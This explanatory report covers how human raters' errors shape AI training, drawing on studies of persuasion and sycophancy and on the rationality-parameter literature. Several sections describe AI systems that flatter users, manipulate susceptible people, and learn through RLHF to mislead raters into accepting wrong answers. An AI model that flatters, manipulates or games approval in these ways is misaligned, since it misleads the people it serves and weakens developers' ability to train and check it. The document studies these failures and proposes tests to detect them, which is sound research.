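| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points in both kinds of situation. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases (35.8 per cent with the neutral adviser and 62.3 per cent with the second), which would reduce that gap from 33 to 27 points, still a large effect.

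Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, because the list of strategies added almost nothing. But the second adviser also had the person's personality test results and was instructed to consider the weaknesses that went with them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an adviser with only a commercial incentive would be equally effective.

Few people noticed the manipulation. Between 76 and 87 per cent of those with a manipulative adviser described it as helpful. In the purchase situations, 13 per cent of people with the second adviser and 29 per cent with the third mentioned signs of another motive without being asked. Almost nobody with the neutral adviser did.

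The participants were shopping for an imaginary person with a made-up budget, so they had nothing to lose. People who spend their own money may know better what they want and be harder to mislead. But raters, like the participants, judge replies to someone else's request and aren't affected by the result, so the experiment is more relevant to rating than to shopping.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

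In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), language models discussed political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence, and conversations with more factual claims changed people's views more. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

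*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are good at persuasion. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that argued for the position. Nobody told them which it was. The researchers compared the change in participants' views after these conversations with the change after a chat about something unrelated.

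| Persuader | Average shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves, had about eight paid hours to research them, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached for another eight hours with a tool that showed how well each of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have said at any point. Their improvement could have been due to chance, and they still did worse than the AI.

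The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' own length and speed. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups of persuaders who made more claims were generally more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI wins by supplying more information. That is plausible, but the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

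The people in the study were poor at telling which claims were true. The share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. By the earlier test, much of this persuasion is closer to manipulation than it looks, even when the AI believes none of its instructions call for deceit and happens to say only true things.

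The AI's advantage extended to small amounts of real money. In the final experiment, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 people rated the same political positions again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment received a new bonus, neither effect on donations was detectable.

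All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, which added to their speed disadvantage. They might do better in person or with people who already trust them. But rating projects usually involve written text from a stranger, and that text may well come from an AI.

### The case that people are hard to fool

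The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. In his view, propaganda, advertising and political campaigns rarely change many minds, and succeed mostly when people already wanted to hear the message.

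Persuasion by AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI system then answered that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months, so at least some participants took account of arguments against their views.

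But the same openness can be used to mislead people. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Together, Costello's two results suggest that people respond to detailed arguments and that the outcome depends heavily on who controls the AI.

The defences Mercier describes depend on people having a reason to be suspicious and the time or knowledge to evaluate what they are told. The participants in Sabour's experiment had little reason to suspect the adviser, and Hackenburg's participants had no time to check dozens of claims. People who already know the subject should be better protected, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among them, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among people who knew less.

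The political effects faded, which supports Mercier's view that lasting persuasion is difficult. But this does little to protect a rating project, which records the judgement immediately, when the effect is largest. The developer may have trained a model on the answer before the rater returns to their earlier view.

### A test with advice on both sides

A team can test its raters by giving them advice that favours the right answer on some items and the wrong answer on others. Suppose programmers compare pairs of programs and pick the working one 80 per cent of the time. The team already knows which one works. An AI adviser then argues for one program in each pair, which the team selects at random. Some raters answer again without advice, as a baseline.

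| Second answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| No advice | 80% |
| Advice for the working program | 92% |
| Advice for the faulty program | 62% |

With 400 comparisons in each row, the margin of error on the last figure is about 5 points. Good advice raised accuracy by 12 points and bad advice lowered it by 18. Only 20 per cent of the original answers were wrong, so good advice corrected 60 per cent of the answers it could correct, while bad advice spoiled 22.5 per cent of the 80 per cent that were right. The larger drop therefore doesn't mean that raters find bad advice more convincing.

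Raters in this example respond at least partly to the merits of the advice. They may also have been less sure of the answers they got wrong, which would make those answers easier to change in either direction. The team can check this by comparing items on which raters were initially equally confident.

If the adviser supports the working program on a share *q* of pairs, the raters' overall accuracy is:

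P(correct) = 0.92q + 0.62(1 − q)

Setting this to 0.80 gives *q* = 0.60, so advice helps overall only if the adviser is right more than 60 per cent of the time. But a hostile adviser can choose when to be wrong. One that is honest on 95 per cent of pairs and misleading on the rest would look helpful, because it would raise overall accuracy to 90.5 per cent even as accuracy on the pairs it targeted fell to 62 per cent. Accuracy therefore has to be measured separately on the pairs an opponent would have a reason to attack.

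A single round of testing also understates what a determined opponent could do. The team can use the results to improve the adviser, then try it on new raters, much as Dezfouli and colleagues suggest retraining their model of people on each new set of results. If accuracy keeps falling from round to round, raters can do worse than 62 per cent. Even if it stops falling, a different adviser might lower it further. A model trained to win raters' approval may go through many more rounds of this kind without anyone planning an attack.

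Another version tests whether raters judge the evidence or just respond to how much of it there is. The team keeps the adviser's message the same length but replaces some true claims with false ones that raters could check. If the altered message persuades raters just as well, they aren't checking the claims. Giving them more time, or letting a second adviser challenge the first, may help.

This last version also works for moral questions, as long as the claims are factual. The team can't say which judgement is right, but it can see whether the judgement depends on facts the rater could verify. It can also give one group of raters the case for an action and another group the case against it, with the same number of claims in each. The size of the gap between the groups' judgements shows how much the choice of adviser influences the result.

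Raters should learn afterwards which advice was misleading, as Sabour's participants did. Warning them beforehand is more considerate but may make them more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work. One compromise is to tell all raters when they join that some items will contain misleading advice, without saying which, and to keep such items in the project after the test ends.

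## Measuring what happens when a model is trained to win approval

Training a model on raters' approval can find arguments that mislead people by trial and error, whereas a hostile adviser has to work them out. Rater errors that hardly matter in a single comparison can therefore have large effects on the trained model. The size of these effects depends on the raters' errors and on how strongly the developer optimizes the model for higher scores.

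### Picking the best of 100 answers

The simplest way to optimise for approval is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a rater error. Suppose also that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors follow a separate bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*.

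This rater has no bias, so the score of an answer picked at random is right on average. But the answer with the highest score probably got there partly because the rater overrated it. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, and this lead divides between quality and error in proportion to their variances:

gain in quality = 2.51 / √(1 + s²)

gain in error = 2.51 × s² / √(1 + s²)

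| Standard deviation of rater error | Winner's quality above average | Winner's error | Winner's score above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 3.55 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 4.49 | 5.61 |

The winner's score rises as the rater becomes less reliable, so a team that looked only at scores would think its least reliable rater had found the best answer. If the raters' errors are independent noise, averaging four raters' scores cuts the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.5 and raises the winner's quality from 1.77 to 2.24.

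With errors like these, a wider search still improves the answer. When *s* is 1, the best of 10,000 has a quality of 2.72, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100. That can change if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, with extreme errors much more common than a bell curve would predict. Suppose the rater judges 99 per cent of answers perfectly, but the other 1 per cent have a flaw that fools the rater into adding ten points. These errors also have a standard deviation of about 1. Yet a batch of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one flawed answer, and a flawed answer then wins almost regardless of its quality. The winner's average quality is 1.53 in a batch of 30 but only 1.09 in a batch of 100, so the wider search gives a worse result.

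If the search keeps finding larger rating errors, the winning answer's quality eventually falls back towards that of an answer picked at random, while its score keeps rising. A team can't rule this out by measuring the rater's average error, because the damage comes from rare cases that a small test will probably miss.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Reinforcement learning changes how often the model gives each kind of reply, instead of picking one from a batch. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number β sets how strongly reward affects the probabilities, and it is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is smaller.

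Take users who state a false belief, and suppose the original model agrees with 20 per cent of them and corrects the rest. If all agreeing replies get the same reward and all correcting replies get the same reward, training has a simple effect:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × reward gap)

Training can make a model agree with users nearly all the time even if each rater only slightly prefers agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction 55 per cent of the time, which is a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry formula. Training with a β of 4 raises the share of agreeing replies from 20 to 36 per cent, a β of 10 raises it to 65 per cent, and a β of 20 to 93 per cent.

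Training can equally enlarge a preference for the truth. If raters prefer correction by the same margin, a β of 10 reduces agreement with mistaken users from 20 to about 3 per cent. The result also depends on how often the original model agrees. If it agrees with only one mistaken user in 1,000, and raters prefer agreement 55 per cent of the time, a β of 10 raises that to only about seven in 1,000.

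Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

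They then ran best-of-N sampling with another model. As N grew, the selected reply agreed with the user's mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others. This is good evidence that the reward gap determines the direction of the change, at least for short factual questions. The researchers had instructed the model to write the agreeing and correcting replies they scored, so the 30 to 40 per cent figure may not hold for replies written without such instructions.

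Average scores can still mislead under strong optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that even when replies that correct the user have the higher average reward, strong optimisation can favour agreement because, as in the earlier heavy-tailed case, a few agreeing replies score extremely high.

### Agreement in preference data

Sycophancy became a standard concern after *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users suggested a wrong answer while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent. One assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Developers have since replaced all five models, but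 the paper's analysis of the training data is still relevant.

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set, and had GPT-4 describe how the two replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. It was right 71.3 per cent of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also preferred truthful replies, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

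Six points is slightly more than the example above assumed, since a 55 per cent preference is five points above an even split. When Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, probably because agreement was only one of many things the model rewarded.

But agreeing with users who are right isn't sycophancy, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply went along with it, in HH-RLHF and two other data sets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

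| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and found mostly where agreement is appropriate, which undermines the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment reasonably well, but not Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. They also point out that a model trained mostly on valid claims might still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

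The three projects collected judgements in different ways. In Chatbot Arena, people voted on answers to their own questions. HH-RLHF told its raters to choose as if they had written the requests, while Community Alignment recruited annotators from five countries to study differences in values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the replies, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer a reply that shares it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits their conjecture, but the data sets also differ in their questions, models and raters. A team could test the conjecture directly by having half its raters write prompts and judge the replies, and the other half judge the same replies.

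Replacing the human raters doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small language model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with instructions that played down the same values. They had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

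### Becoming more convincing without becoming more correct

Agreement is easy to spot if we know what the user believes, but a model can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues that Wu cites, tested this with reading-comprehension and programming questions. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. Nobody had told it to deceive people. If raters can't tell a correct program from one that only looks correct, both earn the same reward, and the second is often easier to produce.

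Marcus Williams and colleagues studied a related risk in 2024 by training models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users while behaving well with the others. An average over all users would barely show such behaviour. Because the users were simulated, we can't infer from the experiment how many real people would reward manipulation.

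### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, showed that a developer's own checks can miss sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

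OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI noted that these user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

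Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

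The user trial was a poor check on this fault because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the new training signal. The experts' doubts were harder to quantify, but the experts were comparing the model with a written description of how it should behave.

We can't tell whether the thumbs data alone caused the problem, because OpenAI made several changes together and didn't publish a test that removed them one at a time. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the fault in the days after the release. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply, but people who use a flattering assistant for a whole weekend may tire of it. The forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

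### What agreeable replies do to the people who read them

People may like a flattering reply even when it makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people did so 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as lying about having sent documents.

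A third set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had said yes in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. That is a high error rate, but random guessing would produce about the same one. To show that the errors favour users, we would also need to know how often the models blamed posters whom the community had cleared. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49 per cent more often than people do, appears to be the average of the 48, 51 and 47, so it should be given in percentage points.

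Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being one of the Reddit posters and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned the poster's actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the group that got endorsing replies differed from the other group on scales from 1 to 7.

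| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read a condemning reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsing one.

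Even so, people rated the quality of the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher. They trusted the AI 6 to 9 per cent more and were 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Telling them that a person had written the reply raised their trust in it but made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

An important weakness of the comparison is that it had no neutral chatbot. In a preprint of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They left out a neutral one partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. The gap in willingness to apologise could therefore come from the flattering chatbot discouraging people from apologising, the critical one shaming them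 into it, or both. In the live chats, where nobody knew who had been at fault, being readier to apologise also wasn't always the better outcome.

The ratings matter more for training than the apologies do. On average, participants who got worse advice gave it higher scores than others gave the better advice. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, and a rater who saw both side by side might notice that the flattering one ignored the other person's point of view.

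### When a system changes the people who judge it

A trained model can change the human judgements that its developer uses to train the next one. If people get used to agreeable replies, they may start to see an ordinary correction as rude and rate it lower. The developer then trains on these ratings and releases a model that agrees even more.

Whether this loop fades out or builds up depends on how much people's tastes change. The model described earlier agreed with 20 per cent of mistaken users before training and 36 per cent after it, with a β of 4. If the developer retrains the original model on each new set of ratings, and raters grow fonder of agreement so that every 10-point rise above the original 20 per cent adds 0.04 to the reward gap, agreement settles at about 46 per cent. If every 10-point rise adds 0.08 instead, it settles at about 78 per cent. These numbers are invented, but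 they show that a fairly small change in raters can make the difference between a mild problem and a severe one.

There is little evidence for the complete loop. Cheng and colleagues show that people trust flattering replies more and intend to return for more of them, which would increase their exposure to flattery. But they tested one interaction per person and didn't measure whether it changed how people judged later replies. They cite a 2025 paper by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot on similar feedback loops in perceptual, emotional and social judgements. Changes in people's tastes might also wear off, as most of the political persuasion in Hackenburg's experiments did, though daily use would keep renewing them.

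The pool of judges can change even if no individual's preferences do. Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's users like being flattered and 40 per cent don't. If a flattering update drives away half of the second group, three-quarters of the remaining users will like flattery, and so will three-quarters of the people who press the thumbs-up button. The developer would see the approval rate rise even though the update hadn't pleased any more people.

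### Why a reward model's accuracy may not reveal the problem

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts raters' choices on new pairs of replies. To test how well this check detects bad labels, Wu swapped the preferred and rejected replies in a random share of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. He then trained two kinds of reward model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with two billion.

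Swapping 10 per cent of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most teams to notice. Swapping 30 per cent reduced it by 4.5 points. The *reward margin*, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies, fell much faster. It halved when 16.3 per cent of the smaller model's labels were swapped, and when 32.6 per cent of the larger model's were.

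A reward model can choose just as well with a smaller margin. If 90 per cent of raters prefer reply A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of 2.2 points. If 16.3 per cent of the labels are then swapped at random, A wins only 77 per cent of the time and its lead falls by 45 per cent, to 1.2 points, but it still comes first. Much of the halving is therefore what a well-fitted reward model should produce when its labels become noisier.

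With only 10 per cent of the labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its preference on 11 per cent of test pairs, though many were probably close calls. At 30 per cent, the correlation between a reply's length and its score had risen from 0.16 to 0.29, so the model relied more on length as the labels became less informative.

Wu also used the smaller reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, then scored the chosen replies with a model trained on the original labels. When half of a reward model's training labels had been swapped, its picks scored no better than random ones, as they had to, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. Yet the corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of replies grew. The highest of 64 numbers is nearly always higher than the highest of two, even if the numbers are meaningless, so a rising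 reward during training is not evidence of progress.

Random swaps are only a stand-in for human error, since they add noise rather than a bias such as a preference for agreement. The damage was far greater when Wu swapped the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins instead of a random 30 per cent. If the raters who supply the test labels also prefer agreement, a reward model that has learned that bias will predict their labels better, so its accuracy will go up.

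### A test that follows approval and correctness separately

A team can look for these effects by saving copies of the model during training and testing each one on questions whose answers the team knows but the raters can't easily check. For example, it could use 400 questions and ask raters who don't know the answers whether they would accept each reply.

| Stage of training | Correct replies | Raters accept, overall | Raters accept, when the reply is wrong |
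|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 55% | 30% |
| Middle | 56% | 62% | 35% |
| End | 55% | 75% | 58% |

Approval rose throughout training, but accuracy did not improve in the second half, with a margin of error of about seven points. Most of the gain in approval came from raters accepting wrong replies, which they did 23 points more often, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The team should consider using the version from the middle of training. It should also read the wrong replies that raters accepted at the end to find out what convinced them.

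Questions of taste or ethics have no known answers, but the team can test for flattery by adapting a method from Sharma and colleagues. The team submits the same poem twice, once as a user who claims to love it and once as a user who claims to hate it, or describes a quarrel between two sisters from each sister's side. If the model tells both sisters that they were in the right, it has flattered at least one of them. The team can count how often this happens at each stage without deciding who was right.

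A team can test whether a new model changes its raters' judgement by having them score a fixed set of old replies. The team randomly assigns raters to use either the new model or the old one for a month, and both groups score the same 200 replies before and after. If the new model's users start scoring the agreeable replies five points higher and the other group doesn't, using the new model has changed how they judge. The team should then keep some raters who don't use the model, and check later versions against their scores too.

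## Correcting for known biases when learning from feedback

If raters score agreeable replies five points higher after a month with a flattering assistant, the developer could discard their scores or subtract five points from the ones they gave agreeable replies. Subtraction keeps the rest of the information in the scores, but someone has to decide that the shift is an error rather than a change in what the raters want.

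### The rationality parameter

Learning algorithms usually allow for human error with a single number, the *rationality parameter* β, added to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

If β is 0, people choose at random, however much better one reply is. As β grows towards infinity, they always choose the better reply, however small the difference. The ordinary formula has a β of 1. Researchers call people who follow this formula *noisily rational*. (They also use the letter β for how strongly training follows a reward, which is a different quantity.)

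The parameter describes how often people slip, but it has no way to represent a slip in a consistent direction. Suppose replies A and B are equally good, but the screen highlights A and 75 per cent of raters choose it. The algorithm looks for the difference in quality that best explains this:

rA − rB = ln(0.75 / 0.25) / β = ln 3 / β

If a shared bias leads three-quarters of raters to prefer one of two equally good responses, a reward model that treats their choices as unbiased will record a difference in quality that doesn't exist. The size of that difference depends on β, the parameter for how reliably raters choose the better response. With a β of 1, the model records a difference of 1.10. A team that distrusts its raters might lower β to 0.5, but that doubles the recorded difference to 2.20, because it takes a larger difference in quality to make three-quarters of careless raters agree.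 Raising β to 2 reduces the difference to 0.55, but no finite value brings it to zero.

The team needs a separate term, *d*, for the effect of the highlighting:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + d)))

A's 75 per cent win rate when highlighted fits any quality difference and highlighting effect *d* that add up to 1.10. To separate the two, the team can highlight B instead for half of the raters. If A wins 25 per cent of the time among those raters, highlighting accounts for all of A's original lead. If A still wins 75 per cent, highlighting had no effect. If A wins 60 per cent, the quality difference is 0.75 and *d* is 0.35.

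This works because everyone agrees that highlighting has nothing to do with how good a reply is. The team has to add that assumption because it can't be learned from the raters' choices.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person as a combination of a *reward function*, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, any reward function fits, because some planner produces exactly that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

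Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits has to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. But some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that description, such as that the person values nothing and just acts this way, or that they value doing exactly what they do and so never make a mistake.

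For any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, another fits equally well, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always pursues the opposite of what they want. If the explanations are written as programs, the second is barely longer, because it only adds two minus signs. Simplicity is therefore not enough to tell someone who wants to be healthy from someone who wants to be ill and keeps failing.

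Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify, for example, how much an arbitrary number changes what this person will pay for wine and for chocolate. This is plausible, but the mirror image is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false. The results assume a reasonable programming language. Somebody could design a language that expresses the right explanation in a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

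Watching a person in more situations can show what they want only if we also make assumptions about how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and matching his bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that Bob is ahead. In practice, we could watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but this would show which she wants only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

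### Three readings of one reversal

Suppose Priya answers both versions of the disease problem. She chooses the programme with the certain outcome when she reads about lives saved, and the gamble when she reads about deaths. An AI system now has to choose a programme for her.

| What Priya values | Where she went wrong | What the system should choose |
|---|---|---|
| Being certain that some people will live | The "deaths" version | The certain programme |
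| Everyone sharing the same fate | The "saved" version | The gamble |
| Never approving a plan that states how many will die | Nowhere | Whichever suits the description she will read |

All three readings fit her two answers perfectly, and would still fit them if she gave the same answers a hundred times. If we assume that wording shouldn't matter, we can rule out the third reading, but we can't choose between the other two. To choose between those, we could assume that her real preference is the one she states when she sees both descriptions. That assumption sets a standard for what counts as a correct value judgement, and whoever runs the system has to defend it.

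Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*. Priya can supply some of them by saying whether she cares how a plan is described. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's views of their own rationality also shift. In a 1974 experiment they cite, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. Priya's judgement of her own mistake may therefore depend on who explains it to her.

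People routinely judge what others want and where others have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share many normative assumptions. They hope that an algorithm given a few simple ones could learn the rest from data.

### Learning the bias from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines whether an algorithm can learn a person's biases from their behaviour. In its example, a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys working through the night. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the planner, whatever its biases were.

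The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the researchers know what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested the method on simulated characters moving around a grid of rewards and penalties. Some characters were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a small nearby reward, and half of them also made random slips. The algorithm inferred what each character wanted, and the researchers measured how much of the available reward a system would earn by acting on that inference.

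| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the character is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the character is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with known rewards for some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

Learning the planner did better than assuming one, but it recovered almost nothing without an assumption about how competent the characters were. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect this failure.

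Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about the method, because the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation. With an optimal character, the exact calculation earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while the learned planners earned between 86 and 89 per cent. But their full results are more favourable to learning, because the exact calculation did better only when its assumptions about the character were roughly right. With a character who was rational apart from random slips, it earned only 8.7 per cent, and its average over all the characters was 71.9 per cent.

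### What biased behaviour can reveal

A bias can even make a person's values easier to infer. A perfectly rational rater would choose A over B every time, whether A was slightly or much better, so their choices wouldn't show the size of the difference. A noisy rater might choose A 55 per cent of the time in one comparison and 95 per cent in another. With enough choices to measure those percentages, we can infer that the difference is larger in the second comparison.

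Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a version of this and show in simulations that systematic biases can help too. In one simulation, an algorithm tried to infer which of four possible sets of preferences a driver had. A far-sighted driver merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, so the algorithm learned almost nothing. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road. Watching this driver typically raised the probability the algorithm assigned to the true preferences from 25 to about 50 per cent.

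The algorithm needs a good model of a bias to benefit from it. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the original guess. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to improve on the original guess. In their tests on small random environments, the one bias that never helped was modelled on prospect theory, which suggests that framing effects may be hard to learn from.

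Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a person can behave almost exactly as an algorithm's model of them predicts and still lead the algorithm to infer badly wrong values. But their proof requires the person to depart from the model at precisely the actions the algorithm happens to observe, which they consider unlikely.

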